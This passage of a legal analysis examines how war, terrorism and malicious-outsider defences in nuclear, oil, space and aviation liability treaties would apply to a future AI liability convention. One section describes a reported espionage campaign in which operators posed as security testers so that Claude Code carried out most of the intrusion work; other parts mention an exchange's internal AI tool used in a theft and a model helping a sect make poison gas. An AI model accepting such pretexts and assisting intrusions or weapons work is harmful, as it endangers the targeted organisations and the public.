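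Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a developer's model to write malware like NotPetya, and a drug company sues the developer under an AI convention. On the reasoning in *Merck*, a defence of "hostilities" would fail. The insurers in that case lost even though their exclusion expressly applied in peacetime, and the war clauses in the nuclear and oil conventions have no such wording.

*Merck* is only indirect evidence of what a treaty means. American courts read insurance exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy. The trial judge also faulted the insurers for leaving their wording unchanged for years while cyberattacks by states became common. This reasoning does not apply to a treaty, because shipowners and AI developers do not write it. Under international law, courts must read a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its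 words, in context and in the light of its purpose. A liability convention exists largely to compensate victims, so a court might well read its exclusions narrowly too.

Insurance cases can also lead to the wrong answer about a liability convention. One case cited by the New Jersey court held that a war exclusion did not apply to Hamas rockets fired from Gaza into Israel, because Hamas was not a sovereign. Under the nuclear conventions, however, prolonged fighting between a state and an organised armed group can be an armed conflict.

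Some insurance lawyers think the case was wrongly decided. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's commentary, criticises the decision for relying on an undefined idea of "traditional" war and on cases from before the internet. That criticism fits the trial judge's opinion better than the appeal decision, which rested on the lack of a military connection. The appeal court's account of the facts is easier to challenge. It placed the attack wholly outside any armed conflict, yet Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in its east since 2014, and the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. A court applying a treaty could reasonably find that NotPetya was an act of hostilities against Ukraine that spread to New Jersey, much as the flare drifted onto the milk plant. A developer would find it much harder to use the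 war defence if the attack had no nearby war to connect it to.

### What Lloyd's requires

In August 2022, without waiting for the courts, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told the syndicates that sell cyber policies there to change their terms from 31 March 2023. Each policy had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. It also had to state whether it covered computers outside the affected state and how the parties would attribute an attack to a government. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), an update from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explains the concern that a government may attack in order to disrupt another country, and that such an attack could damage a great many policyholders at once.

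The Lloyd's Market Association, the market's trade body, wrote model clauses to match. Its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, excludes cyber operations that have a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity. A policy with this clause would still pay if a state agency locked up one furniture maker's computers. It would also pay for computers outside the affected state, unless the attack was part of a war.

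For NotPetya, that last condition would decide whether the clause covered the damage to Merck's computers in New Jersey. If the attack badly disrupted Ukraine but was not part of a war, the clause would cover that damage and exclude only the damage to Merck's computers in Ukraine. If the attack was part of the war in eastern Ukraine, the clause would exclude both. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has required syndicates that want to cover war-related cyberattacks outside the warring countries to sell that cover explicitly, for instance as a separate product. Turk's update also permits a much broader clause, which excludes all state-backed attacks, whatever their size.

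A treaty's war clause depends on the kind of event, whereas the Lloyd's threshold depends mostly on how much damage the event does. A damage threshold makes sense for an insurer, which has to survive a single attack that hits thousands of its customers. It would be perverse as a defence in an AI convention, because the developer would pay for a small state-backed attack but owe nothing for one that shut down a country's hospitals. Even if drafters leave such a threshold out of the convention, a developer whose policy carried the Lloyd's exclusion could owe compensation for the hospital attack and have no insurance for it, the same gap that Ukraine's nuclear operators face.

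The first model clauses gave governments a large role in attribution. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated November 2021, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on any objectively reasonable inference about who was responsible, and did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long or could not decide, the insurer had to use other evidence to prove that a state was responsible.

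The January 2023 version dropped the priority for governments and the freeze on payment. The insurer and the policyholder now consider any objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official accusation, and the insurer still bears the burden of proof. A parallel set of clauses omits the attribution paragraph, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) stays closer to the older approach, requiring the insurer to prove attribution by other means only if the affected government takes too long or does not name a culprit.

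### The Claude espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

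An organisation that lost data this way might sue Anthropic under an AI convention. The war clause would be of little use to the company. The hackers were spying, without force and with no apparent link to a war, so on the reasoning in *Merck* there were no hostilities, whoever employed them. (Under an oil-type clause, Anthropic would rely on the defence for intentional acts by outsiders instead.)

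Whether the Lloyd's clauses would exclude the theft depends on the version. The 2021 definition of a cyber operation covered disrupting, manipulating or destroying information but did not mention copying it, so pure espionage arguably fell outside. The 2023 definition includes copying, but the exclusion would apply only if the theft had seriously harmed a state's functioning, security or defence. An insurer could argue that it had if the hackers had taken a country's air defence plans. Anthropic did not name the agencies or describe any such loss.

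### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, after spending months gaining access, thieves took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a Binance engineer looking for a new job interviewed several times with a fake company, then downloaded a "coding test" that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

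The FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denied it, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*).

If another company had supplied the model behind the AI tool and Binance sued it under an AI convention, the supplier might argue that the theft served a military purpose. A former FBI deputy director wrote on LinkedIn that North Korea uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The court in *Merck* left room for actions clearly connected to "a military action or objective". But a court would probably refuse to count raising money for weapons as hostilities, because much ordinary smuggling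 would then count too.

The standard Lloyd's exclusion probably would not apply either. Its list of essential services includes financial institutions, and Binance shut down for several days, but the public accounts do not suggest that any country had trouble functioning as a result. Under the broadest clause that Lloyd's permits, the size of the disruption would not matter, and cover for the whole 6.3 billion dollars would depend on whether North Korea carried out the attack.

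### Proving that a state was behind an attack

A court applying an ordinary war clause would not need to decide whether a state was behind the Claude campaign or the Binance theft, because neither looks like hostilities even if the accusations are true. Proof of a state's role would matter if an attack came close to a real war, as NotPetya did, or if an AI convention included a defence for state-backed attacks in peacetime. The developer would then have to provide it if the convention followed the oil treaty or the 1997 nuclear text.

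The developer would first have to know what counts as a state's act. Attacks by hackers whom an intelligence service employs clearly count. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private gang's attack counts if the gang acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of that idea in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by rebels it had funded, trained and armed, because nobody had shown that it effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. The 2021 Lloyd's wording was looser and applied to anyone acting "on behalf of" a state. The 2023 wording requires direction or control. A developer who showed that a government paid the hackers would probably meet the looser test but might still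 fail the stricter one.

Evidence that a state was behind an attack is likely to be thin or secret. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible for an espionage campaign that used its AI, as SecureWorld reported in *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). It did not publicly explain how it had linked the hackers to China. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that the company also left out the technical traces that investigators usually publish to help other defenders look for the same intruders. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping its methods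 private, but a court could hardly deny victims compensation based on a conclusion that nobody else could check.

In 2025 Anthropic had no liability to escape by naming China. Under a defence for state-backed attacks, however, the developer making the accusation would benefit if the court believed it, and would also hold most of the records of the attack. At a minimum, a convention would need to require the developer to give its account records to the court and the claimants, under confidentiality if necessary.

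An official accusation is more independent, and it can come quickly. The FBI named North Korea two days after the Binance theft and published a list of cryptocurrency addresses that it said the thieves were using. The list helps to trace the money but is weaker evidence of who gave the orders, and Binance's chief executive said that the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. A court would have to decide how far to trust the FBI's conclusion without seeing the intelligence behind it.

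If a country's official accusation freed the developer from liability, its government might also avoid naming the culprit, because doing so would take compensation away from its own hospitals and companies. A rule like the 2021 payment freeze would be worse, since victims would wait for their money while ministers decided whether to accuse a trading partner.

The milk plant case suggests why this is easier in war. The judge did not need to know whose aircraft had dropped the flare, because flares were part of the fighting all around Saigon. In peacetime there is no surrounding battle from which to infer a military purpose, so the outcome depends on identifying the attacker.

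### How treaties leave out the military

Treaties usually exclude a government's own military equipment from their scope. They differ in what they exclude, and those differences would matter a great deal for AI.

| Instrument | What it leaves out | What the exclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution liability convention, Article XI | warships, and other state ships on purely non-commercial government service | the type of ship, or its service at the time |
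| Vienna Convention as amended in 1997, Article I B | nuclear installations used for non-peaceful purposes | the use of the installation |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | matters relating to national defence | the subject matter |
| EU AI Act, Article 2 | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | exclusive purpose |
| Space Liability Convention of 1972 | no military exclusion | not applicable |

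The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act are the closest precedents for how states would treat military AI in a treaty, though neither is a liability instrument. The Council of Europe convention lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A similar exemption in a liability convention could exclude intelligence agencies' AI as well as the military's.

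States insist on these exclusions because they do not want foreign judges ordering them to pay for damage their navies cause, or asking how a submarine's reactor works. The 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, whose war clause some of the Vienna negotiators wanted to borrow, did cover warships. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had most of the nuclear-powered warships, refused to join, and the convention never came into force. If an AI convention covered military systems, the main military powers could easily refuse to join it too, and it might never come into force.

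A drawback of a military exclusion is that it also applies in peacetime. If an army's AI logistics agent wrongly cancels a town's fuel deliveries during a routine exercise, a war clause would not excuse the developer, because there is no war, but a military exclusion would remove the town's claim under the convention. The town would have to rely on ordinary law, under which the army might be immune and the developer might also be protected. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the United States Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

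### The space treaty

The Space Liability Convention shows that states can accept liability for military hardware. A state that launches an object, buys the launch or lends its territory or facilities must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, without proof of fault. The convention covers spy satellites as well as weather satellites, and it has no war defence. The launching state can avoid paying only to the extent that the claimant state, or the people it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. It loses even that defence if its own activity broke international law. On this wording, the launching state would still have to pay if an enemy missile knocked its military satellite out of orbit and the satellite fell on a neutral country.

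In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. Strict liability suits secret equipment rather well. Canada had to show what had landed on its territory and what the clean-up cost, but not how the satellite was designed or why it had failed.

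The convention already covers some military AI. If software steers a military satellite into the atmosphere and the wreckage kills somebody, the launching state is liable, however autonomous the software was. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, questions whether this is fair to a state that only provided the launch site and had no control over the AI. Li proposes widening the definition of the launching state to include other participants, and reconsidering strict liability where the AI acts autonomously. For damage in space, where the convention requires fault, Li sees the opposite danger, that a state could avoid liability by arguing that it breached no duty because the AI made the decision.

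The space treaty is a poor template in one respect. Under it, states pay and only states can claim, so Canada's government brought the Cosmos claim and no private Canadian could have done so. In an AI convention of the usual kind, a private developer would pay private victims. Drafters could borrow the space rule for a separate chapter, in which the state that deploys a military AI system pays for the harm it does to civilians abroad. The major military powers might not sign, though. They accepted the space rule when few objects were in orbit and damage on the ground was rare.

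### One model, two kinds of customer

Military and civilian AI models are harder to separate than warships and merchant ships, which are different vessels. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and all four also sold their models to the public. Suppose a commercial port and a navy use the same model to schedule shipments, and a flaw in its weights makes it delete bookings that it mistakes for duplicates. The port's system cancels a hospital's delivery of medicine, and the navy's system, which shares some docks with the port's, cancels another hospital's.

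If the convention excluded any model that armed forces used, neither hospital could claim, and a developer could escape the convention by signing one defence contract. If it followed the EU AI Act and excluded only systems with an exclusively military purpose, both hospitals could claim, because the model also has civilian users. The developer would then be liable for a mistake made on a naval base, and the navy might have to disclose its records. If the exclusion depended on use at the time, as it does in the oil convention for state ships other than warships, a model could be both covered and excluded at once, because unlike a ship on a voyage, it can serve the port and the navy at the same time. Only the first hospital could then claim, although the same flaw harmed both.

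A test based on the use at the time would also make proof difficult for the second hospital. The operator normally has to prove a defence, but a claimant may have to show that the convention applies. The hospital would not know which customer's request had cancelled its medicine, and although the developer would know, its military contract might forbid it to say.

The exclusive-purpose test has some support in an older New Jersey case about Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. A manufacturer had paid towards a settlement with veterans, and the court held that, because of a war exclusion, its insurers did not have to cover that payment. Both sides agreed that the chemical's only foreseeable use was to wage war there. In *Merck*, the Appellate Division stressed that this reasoning did not extend to a non-military product that injured civilians. A model trained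 only to pick targets for an air force resembles Agent Orange, but there is little reason why civilians harmed by a general assistant should lose their claims just because an air force also uses it for paperwork.

A carelessly worded military exclusion could even exclude state hacking. Suppose the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had been a unit of a foreign army. If the convention left out all AI "used by armed forces", it would not cover any of the campaign. The victims would lose the convention's protection, and the developer would not need to prove hostilities or any other defence. Drafters could prevent this by excluding only systems that the developer knowingly supplies to armed forces exclusively for military use. The exclusion would then not apply if a foreign army gained access to a civilian service by deception or ran a stolen copy of the model, and the developer would have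 to rely on one of the convention's defences.

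## Terrorism

Neither the nuclear conventions nor the oil convention mentions terrorism, so who pays after a terrorist attack depends on the defences each treaty lists. Those defences lead to nearly opposite results for a reactor and a tanker.

The Nuclear Energy Agency states in a commentary on the Paris Convention that a nuclear operator stays liable for damage from an act of terrorism "whatever its scale", because the war clause does not list terrorist acts. The operator cannot rely on the usual defences of general law either, even if nobody could have foreseen or avoided the attack. The convention's member states adopted the commentary in 2016, so a court could not easily ignore it. For an ordinary plant, the revised convention sets the operator's liability at 700 million euros or more.

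The text in Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide excuses a tanker owner from liability if a third party wholly and intentionally caused the damage, whatever the attacker's politics. The owner therefore has at least an arguable defence if a terrorist group blows a hole in a moored tanker, whereas the operator of a nuclear power station has none if the same group attacks it with the same explosives.

Both defendants would still have a reason to call the attack a war. It is the nuclear operator's only way to avoid liability, and it would save the shipowner from having to prove that the attacker "wholly" caused the damage. No court appears to have decided under a liability convention where terrorism ends and war begins. The United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit has considered the question in two domestic cases, forty years apart, and reached different results.

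### The hijacked Boeing 747

On 6 September 1970 two men with handguns and grenades hijacked a Pan American flight above London. They acted for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group of roughly 600 to 1,200 members. They made the crew fly to Beirut, where other members brought explosives aboard, and then to Cairo. The aircraft blew up after the passengers got off.

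Pan American had bought ordinary cover from one set of insurers and war cover from another, with the American government insuring part of the war risk. The ordinary insurers argued that war, insurrection or one of several other excluded events had caused the loss. The airline would collect about 24 million dollars however the court classified the loss, so the ruling would affect only how much each insurer paid.

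The insurers lost in *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974), where the Second Circuit held that only governments, or bodies with significant attributes of a government, can wage war for insurance purposes. The PFLP had never claimed to be a state, and no Arab state recognised it as one. It used a desert airstrip and a camp in Jordan, but the trial judge had found that it was there only because the Jordanian government tolerated it. The court regarded the group's declarations that it was at war with the West as propaganda.

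The court accepted that an insurrection is a violent uprising by people who intend to overthrow the government and take its powers, even if their plan is hopeless. But the insurers had to prove that the PFLP was trying to overthrow King Hussein of Jordan, and they did not convince the trial judge.

The insurers would also have failed on causation. The court looked only at the causes nearest to the loss, which were the acts of two armed men who hijacked the plane over London, and refused to trace the explosion back to conflicts in the Middle East. It also read the exclusions against the insurers, who could have named hijacking if they had wanted to exclude it.

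### Dust from the World Trade Center

In the later case, a property developer, Cedar & Washington, was turning an office block near the World Trade Center into a hotel when regulators required it to remove dust that came from the collapsed towers and could contain asbestos, lead and mercury. It sued the owner and lessees of the World Trade Center site, and the airlines whose planes hit the towers, to recover the cost.

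The claim relied on CERCLA, the American statute that requires owners and certain others, without proof of fault, to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. A defendant avoids liability by proving that an act of God, an act of war or an unrelated third party was the sole cause.

The Second Circuit, in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2014), held that the attacks were an act of war "solely for purposes of construing CERCLA's affirmative defenses". It read the statute as not requiring that a war involve two states or uniformed soldiers. The judges gave weight to the President's description of the attacks as an act of war and to Congress's authorisation of military force. They also stressed that the hijackers had taken all control of the planes and buildings from the defendants, and that the statute was meant to make the people responsible for pollution pay for it.

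Cedar & Washington replied that the dust would have done less harm if the owners had dealt with the dangerous materials earlier. The court compared the attacks to a tornado that scatters a building. It reasoned that the tornado would be the sole cause of the mess even if the owner had never removed the asbestos, and that the attacks had likewise overwhelmed every other cause.

The judges saw no conflict with *Pan American*. A narrow reading of the exclusions in "all risks" insurance gives buyers the protection they paid for, whereas CERCLA, the pollution statute, has a different purpose. The judges declined to decide whether the war defence would cover any other terrorist attack. According to *Acts of God, War, and Third Parties*, a law journal article, this case was the first in which a court dismissed a CERCLA claim because of the war defence. In December 2014, the Supreme Court refused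 to review the decision.

The choice of defence also affected what the parties had to disclose. Cedar & Washington argued that the third-party defence fitted the attacks better, and that the defendants could prove it only after an exchange of evidence. Because the court relied on the war defence instead, it could dismiss the claim on the written pleadings. In an AI case, dismissal at the same stage would release a developer before anyone had examined its safeguards.

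### Which decision a treaty court would follow

The 2014 case is much closer in form to a liability convention than the 1974 case, which concerned a contract. It involved strict liability and a short list of defences that the defendant had to prove. But its reasoning fits the treaties badly.

The court relied partly on the exceptional scale of the attacks, but the commentary on the Paris Convention rules out scale as a reason for excusing a nuclear operator. The court also deferred to its own government's description of the attacks. A French or Kenyan court applying a treaty would have less reason to defer to an American president's speech, so courts in different countries could read the same clause differently. The argument that the defendants were not responsible would also excuse the blameless operators whom strict liability regularly makes pay. If lack of control were enough, a nuclear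 operator would be excused after any sufficiently skilful sabotage, which the Paris Convention plainly does not allow.

Under the oil convention, a court would not need to read "war" broadly enough to include terrorism, because a separate clause deals with malicious outsiders. A broad reading would also hurt victims, because the oil fund pays when sabotage excuses the owner but can refuse when war does.

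A court applying the nuclear treaties would probably reach the same result as *Pan American*, but for different reasons. The 1974 decision required something like a government, which is too strict a test for treaties whose war exclusions also cover protracted fighting with an organised armed group. The court would have to decide whether such fighting existed and whether the attack was part of it. The 1970 hijacking would clearly fail that test. The September 11 attacks are a harder case because al-Qaeda had declared war on the United States and had bombed American targets before, but lawyers do not usually regard a few attacks over several years as protracted fighting.

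The commentary does not settle whether an operator is liable when rebels who have fought a government for years bomb a nuclear plant, which may be both terrorism and an act of civil war. The operator probably has the better argument. Terrorism is no defence because the treaty does not list it, but the treaty does list civil war, and that defence does not depend on whether the rebels' methods were lawful.

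### What the insurers did in 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, war cover cost airlines about two cents per passenger, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. The policies let insurers cancel on seven days' notice. Most of the major insurers gave notice within a week of the attacks, and the cancellations took effect on 24 September, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, recorded in *Special Group on Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2001).

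The insurers offered a replacement that paid at most 50 million dollars for damage to third parties such as people on the ground. Wastnage reported that airports and leasing companies normally required airlines to carry about 750 million dollars of cover. An airline with the new policy would have breached its contracts, and many airlines faced having to stop flying.

Governments provided the missing cover. Britain covered the risk above 50 million dollars, up to 1 billion (FlightGlobal). Spain did much the same through its state-backed insurance consortium, after European finance ministers allowed member states to take on the risk temporarily (MAPFRE). The US Congress expanded a federal insurance programme and tied its premiums to pre-attack prices (Congressional Research Service, *Aviation War Risk Insurance*). That cover lasted until December 2014 (FAA, *Aviation Insurance*). The American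 government also reimbursed 183 carriers a total of 68 million dollars for their higher premiums (audit report, *Aviation Assistance*). Not all poorer countries could afford to do the same for their airlines.

The ICAO group met in December 2001 to look for a more durable solution. Airline representatives wanted a treaty or national laws to limit or exclude liability for terrorism. Some participants argued that terrorists attack states, not airlines, so states should bear the final cost. One recalled that the industry had accepted war cover for third-party claims only because it was so cheap, and had never accepted the liability in principle.

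The insurers at the same meeting said that they did not need liability limits to build a new insurance scheme. Although cover had disappeared, they thought that a simple scheme with government backing could pay for itself within three to five years. This weakens the argument that exoneration clauses are justified because nobody can insure the risk.

### The two conventions of 2009

Seven and a half years later, a conference in Montreal adopted two treaties on the same day, one on ordinary accidents and the other on hijackings, bombings and similar attacks.

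The *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), usually called the General Risks Convention, covers ordinary accidents. It makes the airline strictly liable to people on the ground unless the damage is "the direct consequence of armed conflict or civil disturbance". On a literal reading, this exemption also protects anyone else the victims might sue, such as the manufacturer.

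The second treaty, the Unlawful Interference Convention, has no war clause and no defence for the acts of outsiders, because it exists to deal with malicious outsiders (Centre for International Law, *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, 2009). The drafters avoided defining terrorism by covering any act that two earlier treaties on crimes against aviation already made an offence, so a court need not consider the attackers' motives. One sentence in the treaty keeps the airline as the operator after a hijacker takes control, which settles the kind of question that lawyers still argue about at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

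Compensation comes in layers:

- The airline pays first, up to a cap that rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. The cap runs from 750,000 special drawing rights for the lightest aircraft to 700 million for those above 500 tonnes. For a Boeing 767, the type that hit both towers, it would be 300 million, or about 410 million dollars at the May 2020 rate.
- An international fund pays the losses above the cap, up to 3 billion special drawing rights (about 4.1 billion dollars) for each event. Airlines collect the money through a charge on each passenger and each tonne of cargo. If the two layers together are too small, claims for death and injury come first.
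- Victims can seek anything beyond both layers from the airline, but only if they prove that the airline or its employees contributed to the attack intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

Liability under the third layer is hard to establish. An airline is not liable under this layer for a rogue employee if it proves that it had a proper system for choosing and monitoring staff. If it proves that it had a system for complying with ICAO's security standards, the law presumes that its senior management was not reckless. These rules give airlines a reason to take precautions, but an airline remains liable under the first layer whatever precautions it takes.

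The drafters also had the seven-day cancellations in mind. If the member states decide that insurance is unavailable, or too expensive for airlines to keep flying, the fund may take over the airline's layer for future events in return for a fee.

Victims can claim only against the airline, the fund, and anyone who committed, organised or financed the attack. Wool, an aviation industry lawyer writing in a personal capacity, praises this channelling because it stops victims from suing manufacturers and banks (Wool 2010). The airline or the fund may still recover from a manufacturer that failed to follow mandatory design rules, but normally only up to the amount the manufacturer could reasonably have insured.

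Wool mainly argues that airlines are themselves victims of terrorism, and that making them pay is merely an efficient way to compensate people on the ground. Wool therefore thinks any liability should be capped at the amount of insurance that airlines can buy on reasonable terms, and regrets that the negotiators weakened the cap. The complaint seems overstated, because a victim gets past the cap only after losses of more than 3 billion special drawing rights, and then has to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

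### Why neither convention is in force

To enter into force, the Unlawful Interference Convention needs 35 member states whose airports have at least 750 million departing passengers a year in total. ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009), the official list of parties, lists ten, the latest of which joined in June 2018. It includes passenger declarations for nine of them, which total about 13 million, less than 2 percent of the requirement. The General Risks Convention has twelve of the 35 states it needs, according to ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009).

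The passenger threshold exists because the fund would otherwise collect too little money. Wool wrote soon after the conference that, in practice, either the United States or most of the European Union would have to join to meet it. Neither the United States nor any EU member state has joined. Wool also noted that pressure for the convention had faded because there had been no major attack on aviation since 2001 and airlines disliked the softer cap. The convention excludes domestic flights unless a state opts in, although all four planes hijacked on 11 September were on domestic flights. Most delegations had thought the General Risks Convention unnecessary because airlines could already insure ordinary accidents at reasonable prices.

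Emergency government cover probably also weakened the case for a treaty. It kept airlines flying, so states could put off a permanent solution. An AI convention drafted after a disaster could stall in the same way if it waited for a fund that needed the largest AI countries to join.

### A mass-casualty attack with AI

In a hypothetical case, a sect of forty people with no state backing uses a developer's model to get past the technical problems that had defeated its earlier attempts to make a poison gas, then releases the gas in a crowded railway station. Hundreds of people die, and the proven losses total $10 billion. The victims can show that the model's help made the attack possible.

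| Rules copied into the AI convention | Developer's defence | What the developer owes | Next source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions | none | up to the national limit, or everything if there is no limit | public funds |
| Oil convention | the attackers wholly caused the damage | nothing if the defence succeeds, otherwise up to the cap | compensation fund |
| Unlawful Interference Convention | none | up to the cap, and more if it was reckless | compensation fund |

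Under the nuclear rules, the developer could not use the war clause, because forty people with no continuing armed campaign are not fighting a war, however many deaths they cause. But if the state had set the developer's liability at the Paris minimum of 700 million euros, the developer would owe less than a tenth of the losses. The developer's liability would be worth much more to victims in a country with no cap.

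Under the oil rules, the developer would argue that the sect wholly caused the deaths. The victims would answer that the model supplied help the sect could not find elsewhere, and that better safeguards would have blocked it. If the developer won, the fund would pay up to its limit. The victims would fare worst if a court followed the 2014 decision and called the attack a war because of its size, since both the developer and the fund could then refuse to pay.

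Under the aviation rules, the victims could recover compensation without anyone having to decide whether the attack was terrorism or war. With the cap for the largest aircraft, the developer and the fund together would owe roughly 5 billion dollars, about half the losses. But that cap is based on aircraft mass, so the drafters would have to find a replacement, and no measure of a model's size tracks the harm it can do nearly as simply. They would also need a counterpart to ICAO's security standards. Without one, a developer could claim the presumption against recklessness by following rules it had written for itself.

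Insurers might cancel every other developer's cover within weeks of the attack, as they did for airlines. If the convention made insurance compulsory and had no fund to take over, companies with no connection to the sect might have to shut down their models or operate illegally.

If the attackers were instead an organised rebel army in a long civil war, and the gas attack was part of the fighting, the nuclear rules could excuse the developer, even though the same model would have given the same help to people with the same purpose. Drafters who want the developer to pay in both cases would have to exclude attacks on civilians from the war clause, or leave the clause out, as the Unlawful Interference Convention does.

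## Deliberate acts by outsiders

Many of the people who misuse AI systems will be ordinary criminals, such as fraudsters, extortionists and employees with a grudge. A war defence would not cover their crimes, so a developer would need a separate defence for them. The oil convention has one for damage that the criminal alone caused, while the Paris Convention has none. Two European instruments offer one only to operators that had proper safety measures in place.

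### The oil clause, word by word

A tanker owner owes nothing if he proves that the damage was "wholly caused" by a third party's act or omission "with intent to cause damage". This defence, Article III(2)(b) in the text from Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, exists largely because of insurers. Von Borries (2009), in *The International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage and Recklessness*, recounts that Britain opposed strict liability at the 1969 conference, saying that its insurers would cover £6 million under fault liability but only £4 million under strict liability. Britain lost the vote by 22 to 17 but obtained the defence, which it had requested in the interests of the insurance market. Von Borries doubts that strict liability had to cost more to insure, because it spares insurers long disputes about fault.

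The defence applies only if the attacker meant to cause damage. If a thief taps a tanker's cargo at night and leaves the valve dripping, the owner is still liable, because the thief meant to steal oil, not to spill it. Recklessness is not enough. An owner can lose his liability cap by being reckless, but the clause on outsiders mentions only intent. The defence probably does cover a saboteur who wanted only to sink the ship, because the clause refers to "damage" and not to the convention's defined term, "pollution damage".

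For AI, the intent requirement would keep a fair number of crimes outside the defence. Suppose a user directs an AI agent to break into a hospital's servers and mine cryptocurrency on them. The extra load crashes the patient records system, and somebody dies. The user wanted free computing power and probably hoped nobody would notice, so the developer could not rely on the defence. The developer could rely on it if the user had instead locked the records on purpose to extort money from the hospital.

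The convention does not define "third party", which leaves unclear whether the term covers a sailor who sabotages the ship he works on. Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* excludes him by requiring that the damage be caused by "another person, not being a servant or agent of the owner". If an AI convention used the same wording for developers, an engineer who removed a safeguard out of spite would not be a third party, and the developer employing him would be liable. A paying user would be a third party, because customers are not the developer's servants or agents.

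CERCLA, the American pollution statute that the Second Circuit applied to the September 11 attacks, is stricter. A defendant cannot use its third-party defence if the outsider acted in connection with a contract between them. The same court narrowed that exclusion in *Westwood Pharmaceuticals v. National Fuel Gas* (1992) to contracts that concern the hazardous substance or give the defendant some control over the outsider. A developer's terms of service arguably meet both conditions, since they govern how customers may use the model and let the developer suspend them. If an AI convention used CERCLA's wording, a developer might therefore not have this defence for crimes by its own account holders.

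The hardest requirement to meet is that the outsider's act "wholly" caused the damage. The next paragraph of the oil convention lets a court reduce what the owner owes to a victim who "wholly or partially" caused his own loss, so the drafters knew how to divide responsibility and chose not to do so for outsiders. If a saboteur was nine-tenths to blame and the crew one-tenth, the owner still pays for all the damage.

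One decided case suggests that courts will not read "wholly" literally, which would abolish the defence because there would be no spill without the tanker. In October 1977 the Soviet tanker *Tsesis*, with a Swedish pilot aboard, struck a rock near Stockholm that Swedish surveyors had found but the chart did not show. The owner relied on the neighbouring defence, for damage that a government "wholly caused" by neglecting navigational aids. Sweden's Supreme Court excused the owner in 1983. On that approach, the ordinary operation of a ship would not count as a contribution to the damage, but a failing by the owner or crew would.

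An English case shows how small the failing can be. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998), a company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. The tap had no lock, and the company had run a pipe past the wall meant to contain leaks. An unknown person opened the tap, and the House of Lords later held that the company had caused the resulting pollution. It reasoned that vandalism is an ordinary fact of life, and that only something extraordinary would have broken the causal link between the company and the pollution. The case is only indirect evidence of how a court would read "wholly", because it concerned a criminal offence that did not require the company to be the only cause. But a vandal can hardly have "wholly" caused pollution that the company also caused by leaving the tap within reach.

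### A tanker sunk on purpose

No published decision by a court or the oil fund appears to have applied the defence for damage caused by malicious outsiders. The closest dispute concerns the *Agia Zoni II*, a small Greek tanker built in 1972. It sank at anchor in good weather near Piraeus on 10 September 2017, spilling roughly 500 tonnes of oil that polluted 20 to 25 kilometres of coast around Athens.

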